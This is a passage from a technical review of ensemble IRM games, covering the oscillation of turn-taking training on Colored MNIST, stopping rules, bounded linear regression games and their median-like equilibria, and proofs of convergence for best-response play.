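In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) warn that testing in a single, badly chosen environment can create a false impression of invariance, so they average accuracy over several environments. By that measure, the game scored 65.7% on Colored MNIST with large training batches and 67.7% with small ones, while the penalty method scored 67.1% and 68.3%. With small batches, all seven IRM variants they compared were within about one point of each other, and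 the game scored lowest.

### Why the ensemble oscillates

Ahuja and colleagues explain the oscillation with plots of F-IRM on Colored Fashion MNIST. To make the swings easier to see, they let each client take five gradient steps per turn instead of the one used in the runs behind the benchmark scores. Training accuracy rises at first, then alternates between about 88%, when the ensemble's predictions correlate strongly with colour, and about 75%, when the correlation is close to zero.

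To see how this happens, write γ₁ and γ₂ for the weight that each client's network gives to colour, with a positive weight meaning that the network favours the label the colour points to. (Ahuja and colleagues code the colours the other way round, so their signs are reversed.) The ensemble's reliance on colour depends on γ₁ + γ₂. For a given image, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to either network's scores is the same vector,

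(true label, coded as 0s and 1s) − (the ensemble's predicted probabilities).

Both clients therefore receive the same error signal from the same image, and their updates push in different directions because they train on different images. Once the oscillation has set in, it goes like this:

1. The ensemble relies heavily on colour when client 1's turn comes. Colour is misleading on 20% of client 1's images, and these produce most of the error. Client 1's step lowers γ₁.
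2. The ensemble now barely uses colour, and training accuracy drops to about 75%.
3. On client 2's turn, many of the errors are on images where colour would have given the right answer, because it agrees with the label on 90% of client 2's images. Client 2's step raises γ₂.
4. The ensemble relies on colour again, accuracy returns to about 88%, and client 1 moves next.

Each client keeps moving its own weight in one direction, so γ₁ becomes negative while γ₂ stays positive. The follow-up paper calculates the cycle exactly for linear models.

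The swings are weak at the start of training, when colour helps classify many images and client 2's steps therefore have much more effect than client 1's. As the ensemble learns to classify those images correctly, they contribute less error and client 2's advantage shrinks. Meanwhile, client 1's network accumulates weight in the other direction until its steps are strong enough to pull the ensemble back.

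This account explains why the clients pull against each other, but not why client 1 pulls so far. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of client 1's images, while shape agrees on only 75%, so client 1 should also prefer an ensemble that follows colour, only with less confidence than client 2. In the earlier example of a Colored MNIST image whose shape points to label 1 and whose colour points to label 0, the best probability of label 1 was 43% for client 1 and 25% for client 2. If both clients could read the two features perfectly and played exact best responses, the ensemble would alternate between these two probabilities on this image. It would choose label 0 either way, so it would always follow colour and score about 10% in the test environment.

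Client 1 therefore probably has to overshoot its own optimum to reach a state that barely uses colour. This is an inference from the clients' optima, and Ahuja and colleagues do not discuss it. It is plausible because they used Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so even a small gradient can produce a full-sized step. It also fits a later finding by Gupta and colleagues that test accuracy fell as clients took more gradient steps per turn and so came closer to exact best responses. If the inference is right, the good test scores depend on the clients not playing the best responses that the theory assumes.

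### Stopping in the low-accuracy state

Since the ensemble never settles, the final predictor depends on when training stops. Ahuja and colleagues first train for a warm-up period of one pass through the data (about 234 steps for 60,000 images in batches of 256), so that the oscillation has time to become regular. They then stop as soon as training accuracy falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold by looking at the accuracy curve, so that runs would end when the ensemble's correlation with colour is low.

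The rule uses no test data, but it depends on knowing that the more accurate state is the one that relies on the spurious feature. The experimenters knew this about these benchmarks, whereas a group of hospitals training a shared model usually would not. Their training accuracy might drop because the ensemble had stopped using a scanner's marks, or because it had stopped using something medically relevant. A low-accuracy state can also be a bad predictor, and the Colored Desprites runs ended with training accuracies of only 53% for F-IRM and 56% for V-IRM.

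The stopping rule also affects the comparison of variances. It ends every run of the game at a similar point in the cycle, just after training accuracy crosses a fixed threshold. This helps to explain why F-IRM's training accuracy on Colored MNIST varied by only 1.1 points between runs, and it probably makes test accuracy more uniform too. Penalty IRM always ran for 500 steps, so its standard deviation of 9.6 points in test accuracy measures variation at a fixed time, whereas F-IRM's 2.7 is for a chosen phase of an oscillation.

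Ahuja and colleagues ran V-IRM for many more steps on Colored Desprites to check whether the oscillation would die out. It persisted at a steady size, with training repeatedly returning both to the state that avoids the spurious feature and to the state that exploits it. They found this reassuring because one can always stop training in the state that avoids the feature.

When Gupta and colleagues reran the turn-taking versions on Colored MNIST in 2022, they got noticeably different scores. They used the same kind of threshold and averaged the scores over five runs. For F-IRM, they also shortened the warm-up so that it ended once both clients had moved.

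| Version and year | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | A (colour agrees) | D (colour disagrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-IRM, 2020 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64 | 59 |
| F-IRM, 2022 | 55.8 | 66.6 | 54 | 68 |
| V-IRM, 2020 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 67 | 47 |
| V-IRM, 2022 | 56.4 | 63.8 | 55 | 65 |

Test accuracy rose by nearly 7 points for F-IRM and nearly 15 for V-IRM, while training accuracy fell by more than 7 points for both. The last two columns, calculated as before, suggest that the 2022 runs ended later in the downward swing, when the ensemble was already using colour backwards. Other settings may have differed too, so the stopping point may not explain the whole change. Gupta and colleagues complain that the rapid oscillation makes it hard to define a valid stopping criterion, and they try to smooth it by having clients respond to their opponents' past models.

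### What the scores measure

The benchmark scores were measured at a selected point on a cycle. They show that the game's dynamics pass through predictors that rely much less on colour than pooled training does, and that a threshold on training accuracy can select them. The scores are not evidence that the clients reached an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no client can lower its risk by changing its own network, but here the next client to move kept changing the ensemble substantially. The equivalence between equilibria and invariant predictors therefore doesn't explain the scores, and for F-IRM the unrestricted game had no equilibrium.

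The experiments also departed from the game in another way. The appendix of Ahuja and colleagues lists an L2 penalty on the weights of the clients' networks, a common device against overfitting. If such a penalty enters each client's objective, cancelling the other clients' choices is no longer free, and the proof that an equilibrium is invariant breaks down. With linear predictors, a convex, differentiable loss and a penalty λ‖w_k‖² for each of m clients, one can work out what replaces it. At an equilibrium, every client's gradient is zero:

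(1/m)∇R_k(w̄) + 2λw_k = 0.

Adding these equations over all the clients gives

(1/m) Σ_k ∇R_k(w̄) + 2λm·w̄ = 0,

which is exactly the condition for w̄ to minimise the average risk plus λm‖w̄‖². The equilibrium of the penalised linear game is therefore pooled training with an L2 penalty, and with a small λ it would rely on colour almost as much as ordinary pooled training does. The calculation does not carry over directly to neural networks, but in the linear case a penalised game that converged would lose the advantage that the oscillating runs showed.

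## Late 2020: when an equilibrium exists, and what bounded weights change

In October 2020 Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar posted *Linear Regression Games*, which they presented at the AISTATS conference the following April. It reduces the ensemble game to two clients fitting linear regressions, which is simple enough to solve by hand. If the weights are unbounded, the game has an equilibrium only when the clients already agree. Bounding the weights guarantees an equilibrium. This equilibrium is usually not invariant, but under certain assumptions it relies less on spurious features than pooled training does.

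### The unbounded game

Ahuja and colleagues fix the representation as the identity, so both clients use all the features. Client k chooses a vector of weights w_k, the ensemble is the sum w̄ = w_1 + w_2, and client k's risk is its mean squared error,

R_k(w̄) = E_k[(Y − w̄ᵀX)²].

They assume that every feature has mean zero at each client and that the matrix Σ_k = E_k[XXᵀ] is positive definite, which means that no feature is a linear combination of the others. (The mean-zero condition is a convenience, since an intercept would do the same job.) Client k then has a single optimum, w*_k = Σ_k⁻¹E_k[XY], and its risk can be written as

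R_k(w̄) = R_k(w*_k) + (w̄ − w*_k)ᵀ Σ_k (w̄ − w*_k).

The second term is zero if w̄ = w*_k and positive otherwise.

Proposition 1 states that this game has an equilibrium if and only if w*_1 = w*_2. The proof uses the cancellation argument from the general game. Client 1 can always play w*_1 − w_2 and client 2 can always play w*_2 − w_1, so at an equilibrium the ensemble must equal both w*_1 and w*_2. If they are equal, every pair of choices that sums to the common optimum is an equilibrium.

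With more clients, a single pair with different least-squares coefficients rules out an equilibrium, so in practice there will hardly ever be one. Even two hospitals that draw patients from the same population will get slightly different coefficients, because each estimates them from its own sample.

### What happens instead

Suppose there is one feature, the clients' optima are 1 and 3, and the clients take turns playing exact best responses, starting from zero.

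| Turn | Client that moves | Client 1's weight | Client 2's weight | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 3 |

The ensemble alternates between the two optima forever, while the clients' own weights drift apart because each client cancels the other's last move. In general, let Δ = w*_2 − w*_1. After T rounds of two turns each, client 2 plays TΔ and client 1 plays w*_1 − (T − 1)Δ, so each further round moves their weights by Δ in opposite directions.

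This is the linear counterpart of the oscillation in the first image experiments, except that the linear ensemble only ever takes the values w*_1 and w*_2. If a spurious feature is useful to both clients, the ensemble always uses it, so no stopping rule can find a state where it doesn't. The image experiments did pass through such states, which supports the earlier inference that their gradient steps overshot the client optima.

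### Solving the bounded game

Ahuja and colleagues then require every weight to lie between −B and B. The game becomes concave, so Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Their Theorem 2 says which ensemble it produces, given three assumptions:

- the regularity condition above (features with mean zero and a positive definite Σ_k);
- realisability, meaning that both client optima lie within the bounds;
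- at both clients, any feature whose coefficient differs between w*_1 and w*_2 is uncorrelated with every other feature.

Consider the simplest case, in which all the features are uncorrelated. The excess risk is then a sum with one term per feature,

Σ_i (variance of feature i at client k) × (w̄_i − w*_ki)²,

where w*_ki is client k's optimal coefficient for feature i. The bounds also apply to each weight separately, so a client can choose its weights one at a time. (A limit on the total length of the weight vector would not allow this, because a larger weight on one feature would leave less room for the others.) The game therefore splits into a separate small game for each feature.

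Take one of these, and let client 1's optimum be p and client 2's optimum q, with p < q. Each client wants the ensemble weight w̄ to be as close as possible to its own optimum. At an equilibrium, a client whose optimum is above w̄ must already be playing B, since otherwise it would raise its weight. A client whose optimum is below w̄ must be playing −B. This leaves few possibilities:

- If w̄ were above both optima, both clients would play −B and w̄ would be −2B, which is below both. So this is impossible, and so is the reverse.
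- If w̄ lies strictly between p and q, client 1 plays −B and client 2 plays B. The sum is 0, so this happens when p < 0 < q.
- If w̄ = p, client 2 plays B and client 1 must play p − B. The bounds allow this only if p ≥ 0.
- If w̄ = q, client 1 plays −B and client 2 must play q + B, which requires q ≤ 0.

If the two optima have opposite signs, the ensemble weight is 0. If they have the same sign, it is the optimum closer to zero. For example, optima of −1 and 3 give 0, while 1 and 3 give 1. In the second example, with B = 4, client 2 plays 4 and client 1 plays −3. In both cases, the ensemble weight is the point nearest to zero in the range between the two optima. The value of B doesn't affect this result as long as it is large enough.

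As in the earlier example with B = 2, the ensemble is not invariant. With optima of 1 and 3, the ensemble weight equals client 1's optimum, while client 2 is at its limit and would need a larger weight to move the ensemble closer to its own. With optima of −1 and 3, the ensemble weight matches neither client's optimum.

### A gap in the theorem

The third assumption restricts only the features on which the clients disagree. Features with a shared coefficient may be correlated with one another, and for them, according to Theorem 2, the ensemble always equals the shared optimum. The proof relies on the argument that otherwise both clients would move to remove the remaining error, but a client whose weights are already at their limits may be unable to do so.

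Here is a counterexample. Let both clients have the optimum (1, 1), with these covariance matrices for the two features:

Σ_1 = [4, −1.5; −1.5, 1] and Σ_2 = [1, −1.5; −1.5, 4].

Suppose client 1 plays (B, −B) and client 2 plays (−B, B), so that the ensemble is (0, 0). Client 1 would do better with more weight on feature 1, but that weight is already at its upper limit. Because the features are negatively correlated, it would also do better with less weight on feature 2, but that weight is already at its lower limit. The reverse holds for client 2. Neither client can improve, so this is an equilibrium however large B is, even though the clients agree completely on the best predictor and the ensemble ignores both features.

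The problem disappears if the shared features are uncorrelated or have the same covariance matrix at both clients. It also doesn't affect play that starts from zero with these features, since client 1 moves straight to the shared optimum and client 2 has no reason to change it. Still, the theorem as written is too strong, because under its three assumptions a bounded game can have bad equilibria as well as the one it describes.

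### Confounders, and the comparison with pooled training

The case for the bounded game rests on a model with hidden confounders, variables that influence both the label and some of the features. Ahuja and colleagues write it as

Y = γᵀX¹ + η_kᵀH + ε,
X² = Θ_k H + ζ.

X¹ contains the causes of the label Y, and their coefficients γ are the same at every client. H contains the confounders, which are independent of X¹ and of one another and have mean zero and variance one. The features in X² do not affect Y but are correlated with it through H, and the strength of this correlation varies between clients. The ideal predictor has weights (γ, 0). For example, severely ill patients at a hospital may be more likely both to have the disease and to be scanned on the portable machine. Severity is then the confounder, and the marks the machine leaves on the image belong to X².

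Proposition 4 adds several conditions. The noise terms ε and ζ are independent with mean zero, and each component of ζ has positive variance. The causal features have a positive definite covariance matrix, the clients' coefficients for X² are not all equal, and both optima lie within the bounds. The strongest condition is that each Θ_k is an orthogonal matrix, which makes the spurious features uncorrelated with one another. Client k's optimum is then γ on the causal features and

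(Θ_kη_k)_i / (1 + v_ki)

on spurious feature i, where v_ki is the variance of that feature's own noise.

Pooled training also finds γ. On a spurious feature its coefficient is a weighted average of the two client coefficients, with weights π_k(1 + v_ki), where π_k is client k's share of the data. It therefore lies somewhere between them. The bounded game, as we have seen, selects the point in that same range nearest to zero, so it can't rely on the feature more than pooled training does. The two tie only if the weighted average happens to hit zero or if all the data come from the client with the smaller coefficient. (The comparison inherits the gap in Theorem 2: if the causal features are correlated differently at the two clients, a bad equilibrium may lose γ, which pooled training would have found.)

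For example, suppose there are two clients and one spurious feature, with Θ_k = 1, noise variance 1 and equal amounts of data. If η is 1 at one client and 3 at the other, their coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5. Pooled training gives a coefficient of 1, and the bounded game gives 0.5. If η is instead −1 and 3, the clients' coefficients are −0.5 and 1.5. Pooled training then gives 0.5, and the bounded game gives 0, which removes the feature.

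Those two outcomes differ greatly in practice. A coefficient of 0.5 halves the damage when the spurious feature takes an unusual value, but the damage can still be arbitrarily large. Only a coefficient of zero limits it, and that requires the clients to disagree about the sign. Ahuja and colleagues point out that two clients can be enough to recover the ideal predictor, whereas the corresponding guarantee for IRM requires more environments as the number of features grows. The comparison is a little unfair to IRM, since Arjovsky and colleagues require diverse environments but not a reversal of sign, and they allow spurious features that are effects of the label.

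Statisticians had already found a similar rule. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) chooses the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst case, and effects that can take either sign come out as zero. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) later used the bounded game to explain single predictions of an opaque model. The method creates artificial environments from points near the input and plays the game among them, so a feature whose effect changes direction nearby gets no credit. This caution is easy to defend in an explanation, which doesn't require assuming that a stable sign means a causal effect.

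### The two-feature experiment

The theory excludes spurious features that are effects of the label, but the experiments include them. In the smallest experiment, X₁ causes Y with coefficient 1 and Y causes X₂, with no confounder. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.2 at client 1 and 2 at client 2. The error below is the squared distance between the learned weights and the ideal (1, 0).

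| Method | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, B = 2 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.005 |
| Bounded game, B = 5 | (0.95, 0.04) | 0.005 |
| Unbounded game | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| Game with an L2 penalty | (0.33, 0.63) | 0.83 |
| Pooled training | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| Penalty IRM | (0.63, 0.44) | 0.33 |
| Invariant causal prediction | (0, 0) | 1.0 |

Although the unbounded game has no equilibrium, its ensemble ends at the same weights as pooled training, probably because Ahuja and colleagues used small gradient steps instead of exact best responses. Adding one small step by each client gives roughly one step of gradient descent on the pooled risk, so the ensemble settles near the pooled solution while the two clients' individual weights keep drifting apart. The game with an L2 penalty also ends close to the pooled solution, as the calculation at the end of the previous section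 predicts.

The bounded game's near-perfect score also has a simple explanation. If Y affects X₂ with coefficient 1, as the pooled weights suggest, a client whose label noise has variance v has the optimum

(1/(1 + v), v/(1 + v)).

That is (0.96, 0.04) for client 1, where v = 0.04, and (0.20, 0.80) for client 2, where v = 4. In both optima the two ensemble weights add up to 1, so they differ only in how much of that total goes to X₂. The equilibrium is the optimum that puts less weight on X₂, which is client 1's. The game did well because client 1's labels were almost free of noise. A regression on client 1's data alone would have done just as well, but someone would have had to know in advance which client to trust.

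The running example from the earlier sections has the same structure, with noise variances of 10 and 20. Its equilibrium is again client 1's optimum, here (0.09, 0.91), while pooled training gives (0.06, 0.94). The bounded game does slightly better but still relies almost entirely on the spurious feature.

A larger experiment used five causal and five spurious features, with B = 2. A predictor that always outputs zero would have an error of 5. With 1,000 samples, the mean errors over ten trials were as follows.

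| Label noise (variance at clients 1 and 2) | Confounders | Bounded game | Pooled training | Penalty IRM | Invariant causal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 4 | no | 0.03 | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 |
| 0.04 and 4 | yes | 0.05 | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| 1 and 1 | no | 0.43 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 1 | yes | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 |

The bounded game beat pooled training in every row, by far the largest margin coming where one client had nearly noiseless labels, as one would expect from the smaller experiment. Invariant causal prediction did much better than either when both clients had moderate noise and there were no confounders. The game also needed more data than the other methods. With 20 samples, its errors ranged from 6.1 to 9.3, worse than always predicting zero, while those of pooled training ranged from 2.8 to 4.8. The game was clearly better than pooled training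 in all four settings only with 500 samples or more.

### More than two clients

A federated system normally has more than two clients, which changes the rule. With a single uncorrelated feature, every client whose optimum is above the ensemble weight plays B, and every client whose optimum is below it plays −B. If the number of clients is odd, the ensemble weight at equilibrium is the median of the client optima, because the clients above and below the median cancel out and the median client can set the ensemble weight to its own optimum. For example, with optima of 1, 3 and 4 and B = 5, the clients play −5, 3 and 5, and the ensemble weight is 3.

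If the number of clients is even, the outer clients cancel in the same way and the middle two play the two-client game. In both cases, the result is the median of the clients' optima, with a zero added to the list if the number of clients is even. For example, the list 1, 3 becomes 0, 1, 3, whose median is 1, while −1, 3 becomes −1, 0, 3, whose median is 0.

Economists know this pattern from voting. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) analyses votes in which the outcome is a weighted average of the numbers that people submit, and finds that a median formula gives the equilibrium. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a family of voting rules takes the median of the voters' preferred values together with some fixed values, often described as the choices of "phantom voters" (*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, 2022). The added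 zero is one of these phantoms. For r clients, the bounded game has phantoms at (r − 2)B, (r − 4)B and so on down to −(r − 2)B. All the client optima lie between −B and B, so the phantoms on either side cancel, and only the phantom at zero, which exists when r is even, can affect the median.

The two-client game is therefore cautious because of the phantom, and adding one more client can remove that caution. Two clients with coefficients 1 and 3 give an ensemble weight of 1, but adding a client with coefficient 4 raises it to 3. Worse, clients with coefficients −1 and 3 remove the feature, but adding a client with 4 restores it with a weight of 3. In the maximin approach, by contrast, extra groups can only leave the effect unchanged or shrink it towards zero.

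With more than two clients, the game's advantage over pooled training is no longer guaranteed either. The two-client proof works because the equilibrium is the point between the optima that is nearest to zero, and a median need not be, although Ahuja and colleagues state that the same proof extends their comparison to many clients. For example, with coefficients of 1, 3 and 4, equal variances and equal amounts of data, pooled training gives the mean, 2.67, which is closer to zero than the game's 3. The median has the advantage of ignoring how extreme the outer clients are, and in other cases it will be smaller than the mean. A spurious feature gets a coefficient of zero only if the signs are balanced around the middle of the list.

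By the same arithmetic, adding r − 1 artificial clients whose optimum is zero might fix this, though the paper does not consider it. The list 1, 3, 4 would become 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, with a median of 1. A coefficient on which all r real clients agree would keep its value, because the real clients would still be in the majority.

### Colour and shape in a linear model

Colored MNIST shows what can happen in the bounded game when the spurious feature helps both clients predict the label. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the dataset to two features, shape and colour, each coded as +1 or −1 like the label, and use this version to study IRM and pooled training. The bounded-game solution below is a new calculation on the same data, using the linear predictor a × shape + b × colour and squared error.

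In this coding, the expected product of two variables is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. For shape and label it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 at both clients. For colour and label it is 0.6 at client 1 and 0.8 at client 2. Shape and colour are related only through the label, so their expected product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at client 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at client 2. Setting the derivatives of each client's risk to zero gives the weights it wants:

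| | Condition for shape | Condition for colour | Client optimum (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | a + 0.3b = 0.5 | 0.3a + b = 0.6 | (0.35, 0.49) |
| Client 2 | a + 0.4b = 0.5 | 0.4a + b = 0.8 | (0.21, 0.71) |

The features are correlated and both coefficients differ, so Theorem 2 does not apply. But the reasoning for a single feature still works if one holds the other weight fixed. For any positive b, client 2 wants less weight on shape than client 1 does, so client 1 ends up at its upper limit on shape and client 2's condition holds. On colour it is client 1 that wants less, so client 2 ends up at the limit and client 1's condition holds. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

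a + 0.4b = 0.5 and 0.3a + b = 0.6,

which gives a ≈ 0.30 and b ≈ 0.51. With B = 1, client 1 plays (1, −0.49) and client 2 plays (−0.70, 1).

Pooled training averages the clients' expected products and gives a ≈ 0.29 and b ≈ 0.60, the same predictor Kamath and colleagues report. The invariant predictor is a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Predictor | Shape weight | Colour weight | Test accuracy | Test squared error |
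|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.29 | 0.60 | 10% | 1.97 |
| Bounded game | 0.30 | 0.51 | 10% | 1.75 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |

The bounded game moves the weights in the right direction and lowers the error a little, but colour still outweighs shape on every image where they conflict. Every predicted label is therefore the same as under pooled training, and test accuracy is still 10%. Always predicting zero would reduce the test error further, to 1. The much higher test accuracies in the image experiments came from stopping an oscillation at a chosen point, and this equilibrium does not explain them.

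Different clients would change the outcome. Suppose colour agreed with the label 60% of the time at client 1 and 95% at client 2. Pooled training would give weights of 0.38 on shape and 0.45 on colour, so the classifier would follow colour and have 10% accuracy in the test environment. The bounded game would give weights of 0.43 on shape and 0.16 on colour, so its classifier would follow shape and have 75% accuracy. If colour agreed with the label only 40% of the time at client 1, the clients would pull the colour weight in opposite directions, both would reach their limits, and the ensemble would be the invariant predictor. The standard benchmark has no such client, since colour is a better guide than shape in both of its training environments.

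## 2020 to 2021: when turn-taking best responses converge

Debreu's theorem guarantees that the bounded game has an equilibrium but gives no way to find it. Ahuja and colleagues proved that two clients reach it by taking turns, as long as any features on which the clients disagree are uncorrelated with the rest. They try to extend this result in their appendix, but part of the extension is wrong. A different argument, based on a potential function, shows that turn-taking also reaches an equilibrium with correlated features if every client has the same feature covariances. If the covariances differ, play can cycle forever, even with bounded weights.

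### The algorithm and its proof

Both clients start with all their weights at zero. In each round, client 1 solves a least-squares problem to find the weights between −B and B that minimise its own risk, given client 2's current weights. Client 2 then does the same, given client 1's new weights. Play stops after a round in which neither client changes its weights.

Theorem 3 has the same three assumptions as the theorem on the form of the equilibrium. Under these assumptions, play stops after finitely many turns, and the final ensemble is the one given in that theorem.

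The features on which the clients agree settle immediately. Client 1's first move takes the ensemble to client 1's optimum, which on these features is also client 2's, so neither client changes them later.

Each remaining feature is again a separate game. Let p be client 1's optimum on one of these features and q client 2's, with p < q and a gap of Δ = q − p. A client's risk grows with the distance between the ensemble weight and its own optimum, so its best response is to make that distance as small as the bounds allow. If clip(x) is the point between −B and B that is closest to x, the two moves are

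w_1 ← clip(p − w_2) and w_2 ← clip(q − w_1).

The variance of the feature has dropped out, so it doesn't matter if it differs between the clients. Until someone reaches a limit, play goes as in the unbounded game: each further round lowers w_1 by Δ and raises w_2 by Δ. Eventually one of them must hit a limit, and then there are three cases:

- If 0 ≤ p < q, client 2 reaches B first, since client 1 starts on the positive side and has further to go to reach −B. Client 1 replies with p − B, which makes the ensemble weight p. Client 2 would like it higher but cannot go above B.
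- If p < q ≤ 0, client 1 reaches −B first. Client 2 replies with q + B, and the ensemble weight is q.
- If p < 0 < q, either client may get to its limit first. The other then goes to the opposite limit, and the ensemble weight is 0.

If p > q, the same argument works with all the signs reversed. Here are two runs with B = 4.

| Turn | Client that moves | Weights (optima 1 and 3) | Ensemble | Weights (optima −1 and 2) | Ensemble |
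|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 | (−4, 3) | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | (−1, 4) | 3 | (−4, 4) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | (−3, 4) | 1 | (−4, 4) | 0 |

In the first run, client 2 would need a weight of 6 on turn 6 to restore the ensemble to 3. Its weight cannot exceed 4, so play ends at (−3, 4). In the second run, client 2 would already need a weight of 6 on turn 4, and is again limited to 4.

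The theorem requires play to start from zero. Ahuja and colleagues add that the starting point makes no difference, but this is true only of the features on which the clients disagree, not of correlated features with a shared coefficient. If play starts at the bad equilibrium from the previous section's counterexample, no client ever moves away from it.

### How long it takes

Ahuja and colleagues bound the number of turns by 2B/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap on any feature whose coefficient differs between the clients. The bound holds because the range from −B to B has length 2B, and each client keeps moving in one direction by the size of the gap until a limit stops it.

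The bound holds only if we count each client's turns separately. In the first run, the bound is 8/2 = 4, but the weights change on five turns, three of them client 1's. In the second run, the bound is 8/3 ≈ 2.7, but the weights change on four turns, two for each client. The bound must also be rounded up, because with optima of 0.5 and 4 and B = 4, 2B/Δ is about 2.3 but client 1 changes its weight three times.

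Play is slowest when the clients nearly agree. With optima of 1 and 1.01 and B = 4, client 2 moves up by 0.01 per round and takes 400 rounds to reach its limit. Meanwhile, the ensemble weight alternates between 1 and 1.01. Near-agreement should be common, since similar clients may differ only by sampling error. That error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data would halve the gap and double the number of rounds.

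The delay adds computation but barely reduces accuracy. After the first turn, the ensemble weight on each feature always lies between the two client optima, so its error is at most the gap between them. Features with large gaps settle quickly, so those still changing in later rounds have small gaps. The proof implies that after T rounds every ensemble weight is within B/(T − 1) of its final value. With B = 4, for example, 41 rounds are enough to bring every weight within 0.1, so there is little point in waiting until the weights stop changing.

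A large B also slows play down, and doubling B roughly doubles the number of turns. In the two-feature experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, the weights took more steps to reach their limits with B = 5 than with B = 2. Generous bounds can still be appealing because the clients do not know each other's optima in advance.

In those experiments, the clients alternated single gradient steps of size 0.005 on batches of 128 examples, for 200 passes through the data. This differs from the algorithm in the theorem and may partly explain why the game did so badly with few samples. In the ten-feature setting with moderate label noise at both clients and no confounders, its error was 7.96 with 20 samples and 7.98 with 100, while the error of pooled training fell from 2.82 to 1.16. Both sample sizes fit into one batch, so both runs had about the same small number of steps. The clients may not have taken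 enough steps to reach their limits.

### Steps of a fixed size

The appendix also analyses a rule in which a client only needs to know whether the ensemble weight is above or below its own optimum. For each feature, the rule should be

w_k ← clip(w_k + β·sign(w*_k − w̄)),

where β is a small step size and w̄ is the current ensemble weight. The printed update has the other client's weight in place of w̄. This must be a slip, because the argument that follows it is about the ensemble, and the printed rule gives the wrong answer. With optima of 1 and 3 and B = 4, it drives the clients to (−4, 4), where the ensemble weight is 0 instead of 1.

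With the ensemble in the formula, the rule works as Ahuja and colleagues describe. Take the same optima with β = 0.1. Both clients first raise their weights together until the ensemble weight passes 1. From then on client 1 lowers its weight and client 2 raises its own by the same amount, so the ensemble stands still. When client 2 reaches 4, client 1 continues alone, and the ensemble ends up alternating between 1.0 and 1.1. The whole process takes about 42 rounds. A tiny gap between the optima no longer causes a long delay, because the steps have a fixed size, but the ensemble never settles more precisely than the step size allows. (Both clients move in the same round here, so the ensemble can jump by 2β. To guarantee an error below ε, β should be less than ε/2, whereas the appendix asks only for β < ε.)

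### A potential function for correlated features

The proof of Theorem 3 splits the game into one small game per feature, which is impossible when the features on which clients disagree are correlated. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, avoids the split. It assumes instead that every client has the same covariance matrix Σ, but allows the relation between features and label to differ between clients. The confounder model satisfies this assumption, for example, if only the confounders' effect on the label and the label's own noise vary between clients.

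Let there be m clients, let S = w_1 + … + w_m be the ensemble, and let ρ_k = E_k[XY] be the covariance of the features with the label at client k. Client k's risk is

R_k = SᵀΣS − 2ρ_kᵀS + E_k[Y²].

Now define a single function for all the clients together:

P = SᵀΣS − 2 Σ_k ρ_kᵀw_k.

Suppose client k changes its weights by d and the others do nothing. The ensemble also changes by d. The term SᵀΣS is the same in R_k and P, and the other term changes by −2ρ_kᵀd in both. So any move by client k changes R_k and P by the same amount. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named games with such a function "potential games".

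A client's best response therefore also minimises P over that client's own weights. Turn-taking repeats this for one client at a time, which is coordinate descent on P. In the first run above, with the feature's variance set to 1, P falls from 0 to −1, −5, −9, −13 and finally −17.

P is convex, and with bounded weights this is enough to prove convergence:

1. A client that moves by d lowers P by at least dᵀΣd. Since P has a minimum on a bounded set, the total of these reductions is finite, so the moves must shrink towards zero.
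2. The weights stay within the bounds, so play must keep coming back arbitrarily close to some combination of weights. As the moves are vanishing, no client can gain by moving away from that combination, which makes it an equilibrium.
3. At an equilibrium, no client can lower P alone. Because P is smooth and convex and each client has its own separate bounds, no joint change can lower it either. Every equilibrium therefore minimises P.
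4. All the minimisers have the same ensemble. If two of them had different ensembles, the point halfway between them would have a lower P, because SᵀΣS is strictly convex in S.

The ensemble therefore converges to a single limit for any number of clients, any starting point and any correlations between features. The individual weights at equilibrium need not be unique, because different combinations can have the same sum.

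Without bounds on the weights, P has no minimum unless ρ_1 and ρ_2 are equal. If they differ, client 2 can add a multiple of ρ_2 − ρ_1 to its weights while client 1 subtracts the same amount from its own. This lowers P without changing the ensemble, and a larger multiple lowers P further. The weights in the unbounded game therefore drift apart, because every turn lowers P without reaching a minimum.

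A similar function covers uncorrelated features whose variances differ between clients. A client's best response on feature i depends only on its optimum w*_ki, so one can use

P_i = S_i² − 2 Σ_k w*_ki w_ki.

This fills a gap in the paper's treatment of more than two clients, where Ahuja and colleagues say that the ideas of the two-client proof carry over. That proof relies on each client's weight moving in only one direction, which need not happen with three clients. For example, with optima of 1, 3 and 4 and B = 5, client 2 plays 2, 4, 5, 4 and finally 3. The ensemble still ends at the median, 3, because P_i falls whenever a client changes its weight.

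### What the ensemble converges to

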